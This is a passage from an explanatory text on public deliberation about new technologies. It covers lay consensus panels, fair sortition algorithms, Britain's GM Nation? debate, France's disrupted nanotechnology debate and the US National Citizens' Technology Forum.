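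Besides the road sweeper and the pilot, the panel had a retired engineer and a student taking A-levels. Deanna Brostoff, who ran a catering business, told Watts that she had known nothing about plant biotechnology and would have opposed it because she disliked "tampering", but could now see the benefits. Dave Chamberlain, a 29-year-old customs officer, had volunteered partly to "exercise my brain a bit". He recalled that members were rather suspicious of one another at the first meeting but much more relaxed by the second.

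At the first weekend, in September, the panel heard from companies and academic groups working on plant genetic engineering. At the second, near Oxford in October, experts explained what the science could and couldn't achieve. The organisers provided a list of 26 experts willing to appear, but members soon asked for other names. By the Sunday afternoon, one of their main worries was that they didn't know whom to ask for the information they now wanted. The Science Museum admitted that it had trouble finding enough experts to meet the panel's demands.

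The panel's interests were wide. Members wanted to know why anyone needed the technology, what it would do to developing countries, who could own a plant gene and whether it had military uses. They eventually settled on seven questions, among them:

- What impact could plant biotechnology have on the consumer?
- What moral problems does it raise?
- What are the prospects for effective regulation?

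The public hearing ran for three days from 2 November. According to Times Higher Education, the experts included a senior scientist from the seed company Zeneca, the chair of the committee that controlled releases of modified organisms, and Sue Mayer of Greenpeace. The panel then wrote an eight-page report without outside intervention. The report gave the technology qualified support, answered the seven questions briefly and made several policy recommendations. The Open University judges that the report was informative but rather bland and had negligible influence on policy.

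The report may have been bland for several reasons. A panel that has to agree on every sentence tends to drop its boldest ideas, and eight pages leave little room for seven large questions. The members may also have held moderate views. A longer report with a section for disagreements would have made it easier to tell which of these reasons applied.

### Who gets a seat

If 10% of a population belongs to some group, such as people with a particular disability, a panel of 15 people drawn at random has about a 21% chance (0.9^15) of including no one from that group. The chance of including at most one is about 55%, and a lone member may feel obliged to speak for the whole group. With a panel of 100, the chance of including none falls to about 0.003%.

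A population contains many small groups. If five of them each make up 10% of the population and overlap only by chance, a random panel of 15 will miss at least one about two-thirds of the time. Organisers of small panels therefore use quotas, which fix in advance how many members will be, say, under 30 or without a degree.

Quotas also correct some volunteer bias, the tendency for certain kinds of people to reply more often than others. If an organiser invites 2,000 people, 600 of them graduates, and 10% of the graduates reply but only 5% of the others, the volunteers will be 60 graduates and 70 non-graduates. Graduates then make up 46% of the volunteers but 30% of the population. To restore the balance in a panel of 15, the organiser has to give each non-graduate volunteer about twice the chance of a place as a graduate.

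Quotas correct only for characteristics that the organiser has counted. Non-graduates who reply to an official letter may trust officials more, or have more free time, than those who throw it away. Paying people, covering childcare and telephoning those who didn't reply will probably reduce this bias more than adding another quota.

When several quotas apply at once, choosing at random among the panels that meet them can give volunteers unequal chances of a place. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over. The volunteers are three younger women, three older men, one younger man and one older woman. There are nine ways to pair a younger woman with an older man, but only one way to pair the younger man with the older woman. If all ten pairs are equally likely, the younger man has a 10% chance of a place and each younger woman has a 30% chance.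 If the younger man and older woman are instead chosen a quarter of the time, and the other nine pairs share the rest equally, all eight volunteers have a 25% chance.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, showed how to do this for real panels, where the number of permitted combinations is enormous. Their program searches for a lottery over permitted panels that maximises the lowest individual chance of selection, then the next lowest, and so on. An older method in common use gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, usually because their combination of characteristics was rare. Organisations that recruit citizens' assemblies have since adopted the new method.

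Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia later showed, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), that an organiser can produce a numbered list of, say, 1,000 acceptable panels, keep each volunteer's chance of selection nearly the same, and draw the winning number in public. If few people without qualifications volunteer, the program may have to give each of them a very high chance, and someone who guesses this could falsely claim on the form to have none. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, by Baharav and Flanigan (2024), therefore proposes a method called Goldilocks, which tries to avoid both very low and very high chances.

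None of these programs can select someone who never replied. They also matter less for a consensus conference than for a large assembly, because a careful committee can balance a panel of 15 by hand. Their main advantage for a consensus conference is that nobody can accuse the committee of picking its friends.

### Other formats

The consensus conference suits a subject on which the questions are still unsettled. A different format may work better if a sponsor already has a definite question or wants figures for the whole population. The sizes and lengths below are typical, but organisers vary them a good deal and use the format names loosely.

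| Format | Size | Length | Output | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | About 15 | Two weekends and three or four public days | Report answering the panel's own questions | New technology with unsettled questions |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 | Two to five days | Recommendations on a set question | A fairly specific decision |
| Deliberative poll | 100 to 500 | Usually a weekend | The same survey before and after discussion | Estimating what an informed public would think |
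| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 150 | Several weekends over some months | Detailed recommendations, usually with votes | A large issue on which the sponsor can act |
| Scenario workshop | 25 to 30 residents, officials, business people and technical experts | About two days | Shared vision and plan of action | Local planning |

Of these, only the deliberative poll normally has enough participants to give a useful estimate of national opinion. A truly random sample of 300 people has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. For 15 people it is about 25 points, so a nine-to-six vote is almost no evidence of what most of the public would choose, and a small panel's reasons are more useful than its votes.

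### The search for "ordinary" citizens

Organisers usually want panel members who are ordinary as well as demographically balanced, but Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010) object in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* that they rarely explain what "ordinary" means. The paper examines the 2008 American forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement. The forum's organisers pictured ordinary citizens as people with no scientific background and no business or campaigning connection to the subject, who together mirrored the population. The forum's materials also implied that ideal members would have no strong opinions or emotions about the subject.

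Having no expertise and having no bias are separate requirements. A woman who lives beside a chemical plant, for example, may have no scientific training but very firm views about chemicals. Powell and colleagues complain that organisers seldom say which kinds of bias should disqualify someone, or why.

They explain this by saying that organisers want people whose views can change. Many theorists of deliberation expect good discussion to move people from private interests towards a shared view, and expect committed partisans to resist. Other scholars fear that social pressure from people with strong opinions will pull uncommitted members towards an extreme. Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb replied that varied arguments, a mixed group and good structure can prevent this. But Powell and colleagues point out that under all these theories, experts decide who is extreme and which changes of mind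 are the right ones. Deliberation theorists rarely require the experts or organisers to be as varied as the panel.

The people who came to the American forum were better educated, richer and more liberal than the public, and they already had relevant knowledge and opinions. Daniel Kleinman, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to organise such projects, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field.

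A panel that included a seed company's lobbyist or a full-time campaigner would have trouble persuading anyone that it was independent, so excluding them is easy to defend, but it is harder to justify excluding people for having opinions. A reasonable rule would be to turn away anyone who stands to gain financially or who speaks for an organisation, and to accept people with strong views provided they don't all hold the same ones. Organisers can ask about attitudes on the application form and use the answers to set another quota.

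### A technology nobody has heard of

A panel on modified crops can start from food, which everyone knows something about. In 2025 a team led from the University of Southampton tried a much less familiar subject, distributed acoustic sensing, which turns an ordinary fibre-optic cable into a long line of vibration sensors. A device at one end sends pulses of light down the cable, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter a little of it back. A passing car or a leaking pipe slightly stretches or squeezes the cable, which alters the returning light. Companies and researchers have used the method to monitor pipelines, track whales and find water leaks. Its use under city streets could also raise questions about surveillance.

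*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) describes its citizens' panel in unusual detail. The team recruited 50 people who lived close to a research cable in Hampshire and London, excluding anyone who already knew about fibre optics. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education, disability, social grade and political leaning, but missed several. In Hampshire it recruited too few people from every ethnic minority group, and in both places it recruited too few people with no qualifications and too many from the higher social grades.

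Forty-eight people completed all 11 hours, over two online evenings and a Saturday in person. Each received £220. The direct costs came to £23,789.80, or about £500 for each person who finished. Almost half went to the members, a third to recruitment and project management, and most of the rest to food and a room in London. The university lent the room in Southampton. The team left out staff time, including facilitation, because they found it too hard to estimate. A full consensus conference would normally cost more per member, since it lasts several times as long and outside experts have to attend.

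The researchers worried that examples from cities would fix people's ideas too early, so at the first session they described only uses at sea. Half the members heard this from researchers and half from two laypeople who had taken part in an earlier public dialogue and read up on the subject. Members produced plenty of relevant ideas for cities, many of which researchers or companies were already pursuing. They also left the first session with only part of the explanation and had to wait two weeks for the rest.

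Some used the time to look the technology up. They found that it had existed for at least ten years and asked why the team called it new. Others thought it was meant to provide faster internet. The team hadn't yet explained that it had recruited along the cable, so when one member noticed how oddly specific the recruitment areas were, some suspected a hidden agenda. A few thought the government had already decided on a use and wanted a justification.

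Several members also couldn't see why anyone would ask them. "I'm not sure how much value we can all add," one said. Another wanted to know what the researchers needed from them. They were used to market research, in which a company shows people a finished product. The researchers' frankness about what they didn't know made some members less confident.

Before the second session, the team sent members a two-page brochure about the technology and the project. At the session, the team explained the choice of places, and researchers moved between groups answering questions. Many members said afterwards that they understood the subject much better and enjoyed it more. Dalgleish and colleagues conclude that members needed at least two sessions to gain a basic understanding. If information is given in stages, they advise fitting the stages into one session or leaving a shorter gap between them.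 They also advise explaining early how academic research agendas are set and what non-experts can add, such as values, local knowledge and awkward questions.

In the final round of voting, governance and cost received 19 of the 48 votes, and environmental ideas received ten, all from Hampshire. Surveillance won few votes as a research priority, although it provoked some of the strongest reactions. The team thinks some members took "priority" to mean that they wanted more surveillance, when a vote could equally have supported research into safeguards. A trial run of the ballot with half a dozen people would probably have exposed the ambiguity.

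Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that lingering scepticism was a sign of a good panel, because distrustful people are hard to recruit. That may be so, but the same researchers sponsored the panel, briefed it and interpreted the results, and they chose not to invite opposing sides. Some of the suspicion was a sensible response to this arrangement, which the Danish steering committee exists partly to avoid.

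### How a panel goes wrong

One-sided briefing often shows in the questions a panel writes. If they are all about managing the technology, members may have heard only from people who want it. In Britain, Chamberlain remarked at the second weekend that the panel hadn't yet met anyone fiercely opposed to plant biotechnology. Greenpeace appeared at the public hearing, too late to influence the questions, though it could still influence the answers. The panel still asked why the technology was needed, so the briefing hadn't limited members to questions about managing it. An organiser can reduce the risk of one-sided briefing by asking a supporter and an opponent to mark what is missing from the background paper, and by asking the panel after the first weekend whom it hasn't heard from.

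Experts can also narrow a panel's choices by deciding what is realistic. The typical sign is that a proposal disappears from the draft after somebody calls it impractical without saying what it would cost or who has tried it. Members may also start to apologise before making suggestions. In the acoustic sensing panel, some people held back ideas at first because they feared being wrong or looking ignorant. Les Levidow made a similar point when he accused the British conference of trying to "technologize democracy", by which he meant turning a political choice into a matter for experts. Experts do sometimes know that something can't be done, but the facilitator should still ask them what would have to change to make it possible, and put the same question to a specialist from a competing field.

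Dominant speakers are harder to deal with because they may be the most enthusiastic members. If 15 people share an hour equally, each gets four minutes, so two confident talkers can easily use up everyone else's time. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. A couple of members of the acoustic sensing panel said they had grasped the technology quickly and then made factual mistakes that nobody corrected, though the researchers thought this did little harm. Facilitators can note who has spoken, use groups of seven or eight, and collect ideas in writing before anyone talks.

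Quotas don't solve this problem, since a member can attend and say nothing. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), an article from the European Commission's research news service, describes a project that trains facilitators to value different ways of speaking and to notice who has power in the room. It also recommends help with childcare and transport, and regular checks on how members are coping. In Colchester, England, the project has tried involving affected communities in setting an assembly's agenda. It is also testing a separate assembly for people who have experienced insecure housing. A separate group lets people work out what they think before they face more practised speakers, but it loses the mixture of views that a lay panel is meant to have.

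Forced agreement usually happens late, when people are tired and the press conference is close. Strong claims turn into calls for "further consideration", and a member who objected a day earlier signs without being able to say what changed. Danish panels could avoid this because their reports listed remaining disagreements as well as consensus. Organisers who want the same result should tell members at the first meeting that they may write a dissent, and set aside time for drafting it.

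## Opening the debate to everyone: modified crops in Britain, nanotechnology in France

An open national debate lets anyone take part, whereas a lay panel includes perhaps 15 people and everyone else can only read their report. Britain held an open debate on modified crops in 2003, and France held one on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010. So many opponents of modified crops took part in the British debate that the results could not show what the country as a whole thought. In France, the fiercest opponents of nanotechnology went to the meetings to stop them.

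### Britain decides to ask everyone

The British argument over modified food became national in 1998. Joss (2005), in *Between Policy and Politics*, recounts how the retailer Iceland banned modified ingredients from its own products that spring, and how a newspaper then reported research suggesting that modified potatoes harmed rats. Two tabloids campaigned against the crops, and by autumn 1999 various retailers had withdrawn modified products. Campaigners also attacked fields where the government was testing how the crops affected farmland wildlife.

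In 2000 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, a new advisory body whose members included critics of the technology, began work. A year later it urged the government to hold a public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. It wanted policy to "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist" (quoted in Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*).

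In July 2002 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed to hold the debate, called GM Nation?, alongside a review of the science and a study of the costs and benefits. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the commission, also chaired the independent steering board that oversaw the debate. The board included the chair of a biotechnology industry association and the director of Five Year Freeze, a coalition that wanted a moratorium on the crops. The Central Office of Information, a government agency, did much of the practical work, which worried some observers because the agency was close to ministers and had little experience of such exercises.

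The commission had asked for £1 million, and the prime minister approved £250,000. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reported that eleven advisers called this sum "derisory" and warned that the debate might look like a public relations exercise. After Grant complained on radio and in the newspapers, the government doubled the budget and moved the deadline to July 2003. Grant still thought the budget far too small. "We ran the debate on empty the whole time," he says in the Open University's *GM*. Michael Meacher, a minister until 2003, says in the same source that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

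Even the later deadline fell before the autumn, when scientists would publish the field trial results. People therefore had to discuss the crops without the most important new evidence, although the decision was only months away. This was very late by the standard of early debate, but the government hadn't yet licensed the crops, so participants had a real decision to argue about.

### Six weeks of meetings

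The board let laypeople help choose the questions. In November 2002 it began a series of nine workshops, each lasting about three hours. Eight were for members of the public who weren't already involved in the subject, and the ninth was for campaigners from both sides. The participants' concerns, which included food, choice, trust and ethics, became 13 questions on a feedback form.

The debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It opened with six regional meetings, in Birmingham, Swansea, Taunton, Belfast, Glasgow and Harrogate. According to Hansard (2003), the parliamentary record, these were open to all, with tickets allocated first come, first served. About 1,000 people attended them. Councils and other large organisations held about 40 more meetings, and local groups held over 600. The board estimated that some 20,000 people attended all the meetings combined.

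Volunteers did much of the organising, which kept the cost down. The £500,000 budget was about £25 for each person who came to a meeting, compared with about £500 per participant for the acoustic sensing panel in Hampshire and London. But people at the meetings got much less than the panel's participants did. Many had a single evening, and the booklet, film and CD-ROM reached the public only shortly before or during the meetings.

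At the large meetings, people talked to one another at tables. Grant, who listened in, thought this forced them to confront other views and give evidence for their own. Karly Graham, a campaigner against the crops, found the event "laughable" and amateurish. She remembered a cartoonist who was there to capture the essence of the discussion but failed to.

The board knew that people who choose to attend a public meeting on modified crops might not think like those who stay at home. It therefore recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population for ten closed discussion groups, which it called "narrow but deep". Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject on their own, using the official materials and anything else they could find, and kept diaries. They filled in the same form as everyone else at the start and again at the second meeting.

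### Three measurements of public opinion

By the end the board had received 36,557 completed forms, about half on paper and half through the website. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), on a campaign group's site, reproduces the board's analysis. Of the respondents, 54% never wanted to see modified crops grown in the United Kingdom. Only 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat modified food.

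Biotechnology companies rejected the result at once. "Public meetings do not equal public opinion," said Paul Rylott, who spoke for firms including Monsanto and Bayer. The board had read 200 of the written comments for signs of an organised campaign, and found only three that repeated the same text. However, Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reported that groups opposed to the crops, such as the National Federation of Women's Institutes, had urged their members to attend. The board's check could detect only copied text, so it would have missed members who came at a group's urging and wrote comments in their own words.

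For a better test, Rowe, Pidgeon and the other evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to put the form's questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people straight after the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed modified food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The table compares some of the answers. For the last two rows, the form's questions were specifically about cheaper food and about using less pesticide and fertiliser.

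| Statement | Agreed on the open forms | Agreed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| The crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers | 14% | 45% |
| They could benefit the environment | 14% | 44% |

The 36,557 respondents had chosen themselves, so their number does not make them representative, although a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Suppose that 36% of the public oppose modified food, as in the survey, and that each opponent is nine times as likely as anyone else to go to a meeting. Opponents will then outnumber everybody else by about five to one (0.36 × 9 = 3.24, against 0.64). Observers counted almost exactly this ratio at the meetings, according to Coghlan. It could arise without anyone organising opponents to attend,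 because people who feel strongly are more willing to give up an evening.

The closed groups differed from both. At first their members were mostly uncertain and often felt unable to give an opinion. After two weeks of looking into the subject, they were more worried about all the commonly discussed risks, but more willing to accept that the crops might bring medical benefits or help developing countries. They never shared the outright opposition of many people at the open meetings. They wanted more trials, firm regulation and some benefit to society before anyone went ahead.

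The board concluded from these groups that people's attitudes harden as they engage with the subject. This is one of its most quoted conclusions, but it is weaker than it sounds. Even if the 77 members had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. Members also chose their own reading, and the board admitted that most relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. There was no similar group that did no reading, so the change might partly reflect the news coverage that summer.

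The survey isn't a definitive measure of public opinion either. Two in five of the people interviewed took neither side, and many of them had probably thought little about the subject. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that British opinion was fragmented, with considerable ambivalence as well as outright opposition. The title of FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) sums up the comparison fairly, but it doesn't follow that the public wanted the crops. All the measurements found widespread worry about long-term health effects and enthusiasm among no more than a small minority, and a government could safely rely on those findings.

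### The evaluators and the minister

The board's report, published on 24 September 2003, had seven main messages. People were generally uneasy, grew more so as they learned more, and showed little support for early commercial growing. They distrusted both the government and multinational companies. They badly wanted information from sources they could trust, and saw developing countries as a special case. They valued the debate, although many suspected the government had already made up its mind.

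The original plan did not include evaluation. The budget could not cover it, and the evaluators worked unpaid. They had to press the board to state its aims, and received the final list only after the first workshop. Most of the aims, such as being "innovative", could not be measured. This mattered in practice because an organiser who hasn't decided whether a debate is meant to measure opinion, inform people or hear new arguments cannot sensibly choose between an open meeting and a recruited group.

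Rowe and colleagues found that participants enjoyed the large meetings and mostly thought them fair and competently run. They also found that the participants did not represent the wider public, that time and money were short, and that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues blame some of the faults on political pressure and the tight budget, and others on a lack of knowledge about how to design such a debate. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (Curry 2003), a committee of MPs also called the debate innovative and criticised its unclear aims.

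On 9 March 2004, Beckett announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the modified beet and oilseed rape in the trials because of the harm to farmland wildlife (Hansard, 2004). It would accept modified maize in principle, provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in some equally harmless way, and that the companies monitored herbicide use and submitted new evidence for any renewal of their licence in 2006. Beckett also promised a statutory code of practice to protect other farmers' crops, and consultation on industry-funded compensation for those who lost money.

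John Whittingdale, for the opposition, asked "What was the point of having that debate" if ministers were going to ignore it. He claimed it had shown that 90% of the public opposed the crops, a mistake the survey should have prevented. Beckett replied that the commission had never intended a referendum. Its purpose was to explore the range of people's concerns and questions.

This was accurate, and Grant had often said the same. The government also kept its promise to respond publicly. But the decisions on beet, rape and maize all followed the field trials, and would probably have been the same without the debate. Beckett presented the rules on labelling and on separating crops as what the public wanted, but some of them came from the commission's advice, so it is hard to credit them to the debate. A few months later, Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, asked how policymakers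 should choose when the science, the economics and the public debate conflict. Ministers had never said how they would choose, so they were free to follow the science.

The maize decision soon mattered less because the company pulled out, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported. The public seems to have kept its faith in such exercises. In the MORI survey, taken before the decision, 77% thought debates of this kind very or fairly useful for other new technologies.

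### Seventeen meetings in France

France has a permanent body for public debates, the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP). It mostly deals with projects such as ports, gas pipelines and railway lines, which have a developer, a route and neighbours. In 2009 eight ministers asked it to hold a much broader national debate on how to develop and regulate nanotechnology. Jean Bergougnoux, a former head of the electricity company EDF, chaired the seven-member commission that ran the debate.

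The plan was for 17 public meetings around the country, beginning on 15 October 2009. The day before, Bergougnoux told *Le Monde* that he hoped to reach between 10,000 and 12,000 people. The commission eventually counted 3,216. Both the forecast and the count appear in Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *Révélations* (2010), a pamphlet by a Grenoble group that had campaigned against nanotechnology since 2003. The group put the cost at three million euros, which would be more than 900 euros per attendee.

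Protesters heckled the speakers and brought several meetings to a halt. By the group's account, half of the 17 meetings never took place as planned. The organisers searched people at the door and asked them to sign a promise not to disrupt the debate. According to CNDP's *Rapport d'activité 2009/2010* (2010), when this failed and they had to suspend a meeting, the speakers moved to another room and carried on in front of a camera. Anyone watching on the internet could send in questions and comments. Sometimes part of the audience stayed in the hall, followed the discussion on a large screen and asked questions too. They felt they should go first because they had made the journey.

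When the organisers had to cancel a meeting, they held a private one with invited guests and put it online. Newspapers repeatedly called this a debate without a public. The last three meetings, in Montpellier, Nantes and Paris, became internet broadcasts from Paris, and the debate closed on 23 February 2010.

The commission's president, Philippe Deslandes, thought the subject was so broad that it had put people off. Those who did come knew little about nanotechnology and wanted information more than discussion, so the experts tended to talk to each other. For future debates, he wanted a narrower topic and an information campaign beforehand.

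Most importantly, Deslandes admitted that the essential question of whether to develop nanotechnology at all seemed "outdated or already settled", because by then the state had created Minatec, a nanotechnology centre in Grenoble, and launched Nano-Innov, a national plan for the field. Participants often discussed whether particular products were useful or futile, but never really discussed the purpose of the whole effort. Yet he described the question of need as the essence of a public debate, and cited the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement under which the public should take part while all options are still open.

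### Does taking part mean accepting?

Pièces et Main d'œuvre based its argument on a slogan it attributed to sociologists at France Telecom, "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" (to make people take part is to make them accept). On this view, a government that has already built the research centre loses nothing by holding a debate, because critics will argue about labels and safety limits, and the government can then say that it has consulted them. The group especially scorned the environmental organisations that joined in, saying they had made themselves inaudible by accepting a seat on the platform.

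It also listed the questions that it thought the debate had avoided: why anyone would need these technologies, why these instead of others, who benefits, and what causes the problems they are supposed to solve. James Wilsdon considered similar questions essential to upstream engagement. The group accused the organisers of dividing the meetings into safe topics and preparing 147 questions in advance so that nothing would surprise them. According to its pamphlet, an adviser to the commission explained that scientists had feared unforeseen questions if anybody lifted "the lid".

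The organisers saw the protesters as a small group trying to silence everyone else. Bergougnoux said that Pièces et Main d'œuvre was manipulating several other groups, and that the protesters cared mainly about how democracy works. Dominique Grand, deputy director of the Grenoble site of CEA, a public research body, went further, saying that they opposed free expression and elected representation and that nanotechnology was "only a pretext". The pamphlet quotes these remarks to mock them, so they may not show the organisers' case at its best. The CNDP defended the move to the internet as a way to let everyone who wished to speak take part. It also thought the debate had shown that people wanted more information and open, responsible regulation.

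The protesters were largely right that the debate came too late, as Deslandes conceded. Their slogan is less convincing, because taking part in GM Nation? didn't make people accept modified crops, and members of the closed groups became more worried. However, the slogan may better describe how a government can use a debate than how the debate affects participants. British ministers thanked the participants and then accepted the maize in principle.

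The organisers were right that stopping a meeting deprives other people, including other critics, of the chance to speak. Friends of the Earth took part in 11 meetings before it gave up and left. Pièces et Main d'œuvre replied in effect that there was hardly anyone to silence, because the halls in Lyon and Marseille would have been empty without the protesters. That is a good reason not to hold such meetings, but it does not justify shouting down the few people who came.

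### What France did next

France later became the first European country to make companies declare nanomaterials. A law of 12 July 2010 created the duty, and declarations began in 2013. Companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form must report the quantities and uses to the authorities.

The law came less than five months after the debate, but the plan for compulsory declaration predated the debate. An earlier law, of 3 August 2009, had called for the public debate and set compulsory declaration as a goal to be reached within two years. The debate may have kept attention on the subject or influenced details of the scheme, but Parliament would probably have passed the measure anyway.

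The July 2010 law also requires the responsible ministry to tell the public what it did about the result of any later CNDP debate on a general policy. Deslandes described this requirement as filling a gap in the law.

### Participation without an invitation

French protesters who disrupted the meetings took part in the politics of nanotechnology without accepting the organisers' terms. Scholars call this uninvited participation, meaning public involvement that citizens or groups start themselves, outside any exercise organised for them. The attacks on British trial fields were another example. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* (Wehling, 2012) uses cases from medicine and the environment to show that the term covers much more than protest.

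Patients with rare diseases are his main example. Companies and universities have often neglected these diseases, which the European Union defines as affecting no more than 5 in 10,000 people. Patients' associations have responded by collecting members' experiences of symptoms and treatments, paying for small research projects, supporting doctoral students and connecting scattered research teams. In North America, a movement of breast cancer activists argues that research concentrates too much on genes and lifestyle, and wants more work on environmental causes. Uninvited groups can also campaign for a technology, as Greenpeace did in the 1990s when it promoted a refrigerator without CFC gases.

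The ETC Group is a small Canadian organisation that studies new technologies and their effects on poorer people. Early in 2003, its report *The Big Down* called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had assessed them. The group and others later argued that funders were spending too little on studying the risks, and that researchers could not judge the toxicity of a nanomaterial from that of the same substance in bulk.

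No government imposed a general moratorium. The British academies considered and rejected the idea in their 2004 report, but they advised against releasing free nanoparticles into the environment, for example to clean up polluted ground, until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Wehling credits environmental and consumer groups with helping put the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology on the official research agenda. Toxicologists were raising similar concerns, so it is hard to say how much the ETC Group achieved alone. It did get people to discuss whether production should go ahead at all, which the French debate six years later failed to do.

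Wehling thinks that uninvited groups are usually more effective than lay panels, and gives plausible reasons. Members of uninvited groups have a strong interest in the subject, learn a great deal about it and stay involved for years. Organisers of lay panels, by contrast, look for people with no involvement in the subject and bring them together for a few days. However, his evidence comes largely from groups that succeeded, and he accepts that many don't. A fair comparison would also have to include little-known groups.

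He also defends the groups' legitimacy. A patients' association openly pursues its members' interests, but if those interests have not been considered, putting them forward makes research policy fairer. This argument works well for people with a neglected disease, but less well for a group such as Pièces et Main d'œuvre, which spoke about the future of society as a whole without any obvious way for society to disagree with it.

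Even patients' associations have weaknesses, and Wehling takes three from the sociologist Steven Epstein. Leaders may not speak for ordinary members. Members who master the science can drift away from the others and become less critical of researchers. Drug companies have also funded some associations and used them for their own purposes. Organisers who want to hear from such groups should therefore ask who funds them and how they decide what to say. It is also reasonable to ask the sponsor of a lay panel the same questions.

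### Seeing a boycott coming

Suspicion of the government is by itself a poor predictor of a boycott. Many people in Britain thought the outcome of GM Nation? was already decided, but thousands still came. British campaigners had good reasons to take part, because the decision was still open, one of their leaders sat on the steering board, and Beckett had promised a public response. They also had a good chance of doing well in an open debate, so a disproportionate turnout of opponents was a more likely problem than a boycott.

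A boycott is much more likely when opponents can point to something the sponsor has already built, funded or scheduled. The CNDP met the same objection in its debate on a new nuclear reactor at Penly, because a national investment plan already scheduled the reactor to start up in 2017. In response to a request, it commissioned an independent study of alternative energy policies. The study didn't reopen the plan, but it gave critics some evidence to use and a reason to attend.

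An organiser can also check for warning signs by showing a draft programme to the technology's harshest critics and asking them to mark the session in which they could argue against the technology as a whole. If they can't find one, they may well interrupt a meeting to make their argument. In France, each meeting had its own themes, and no part of the series focused on whether the country needed nanotechnology.

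Recording who refuses to help, and why, is also useful. A radical group may simply refuse everything, but complaints from people who would normally take part are more serious. The French Greens welcomed the debate in October 2009 and promised to attend all 17 meetings. By January 2010, their Rhône branch was calling it "a public masquerade". The meetings formally continued, but the organisers had lost the critics most willing to talk to them.

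Low interest among people other than the protesters makes disruption easier. The CNDP noticed that turnout at its debates depended heavily on press coverage, and that people came when they felt they could influence a decision. A total of 3,216 people over 17 meetings averages fewer than 200 per meeting. Grand estimated that the protesters could mobilise a few dozen people in each city, enough to stop a meeting of that size. If few people have registered a fortnight beforehand, postponing the event may be wiser than hiring guards.

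An organiser who sees several of these signs should first ask the sponsor to reopen a real decision, and then ask the opponents on what terms they would attend. They might want to choose half the speakers, or hold their own meeting at the sponsor's expense, with a minister present to answer questions. If they still refuse, the organiser should at least let them publish their reasons alongside the official documents. Moving the debate to a small invited panel would avoid the disruption, but it would not answer an objection that the decision has already been made.

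## Measuring what deliberation changes: the nanotechnology experiments

GM Nation? left it unclear how far learning about a technology changes people's opinions of it. In March 2008 American researchers investigated this question for nanotechnology by giving lay panellists the same questionnaire before and after a month of study and discussion. They published enough of the results for outsiders to check their conclusions.

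### Six panels on human enhancement

The National Citizens' Technology Forum was about using nanotechnology, along with biotechnology, computing and brain science, to enhance human abilities. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University ran it with money from the National Science Foundation. Universities in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin each recruited a panel. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe the procedure.

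Each panellist received a 61-page briefing paper, which a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology and the director of an American nanotechnology project had checked for accuracy and balance. Each panel met for a weekend, and then all six joined nine two-hour online sessions, where members typed questions and comments to one another and to five academic experts. At a second weekend each panel wrote its own report. The organisers paid $500 to everyone who finished. By the end, 70% of panellists preferred to deliberate face to face, up from 33% at the start, and only 3% preferred to do so online.

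All six panels doubted that regulation would be effective and wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people. The fullest analysis of the questionnaires is by the political scientist Michael Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*. (Matthew Cobb, the historian who wrote about Asilomar, is a different person.)

Accounts of the forum disagree about its size, mostly because they count people at different stages.

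| People | Stage |
|---|---|
| 352 | Applied |
| 89 | Selected, and completed the first questionnaire |
| 86 | Taking part at the start, according to Powell and colleagues |
| 85 | Came to the first meeting, according to Cobb |
| 74 | Took part to the end |
| 73 | The most whose answers Cobb could compare before and after |

Few Republicans took part. Cobb writes that only 11 applicants were Republicans, whereas Hamlett and colleagues give the figure as 11% of applicants, or about 39 people. One of these figures is presumably a mistake. Both sources say that Republicans made up 9% of the selected panellists, or about eight people, compared with 27% of the public. The organisers had meant to exclude anyone who worked for a business involved in the technologies, but Powell and colleagues found that 14 of the people selected had said they worked for one.

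### Learning the facts

The questionnaire included six multiple-choice questions, such as what nanotechnology refers to and what a "transhumanist" is. On average, panellists answered 3.97 correctly before the forum and 5.27 afterwards.

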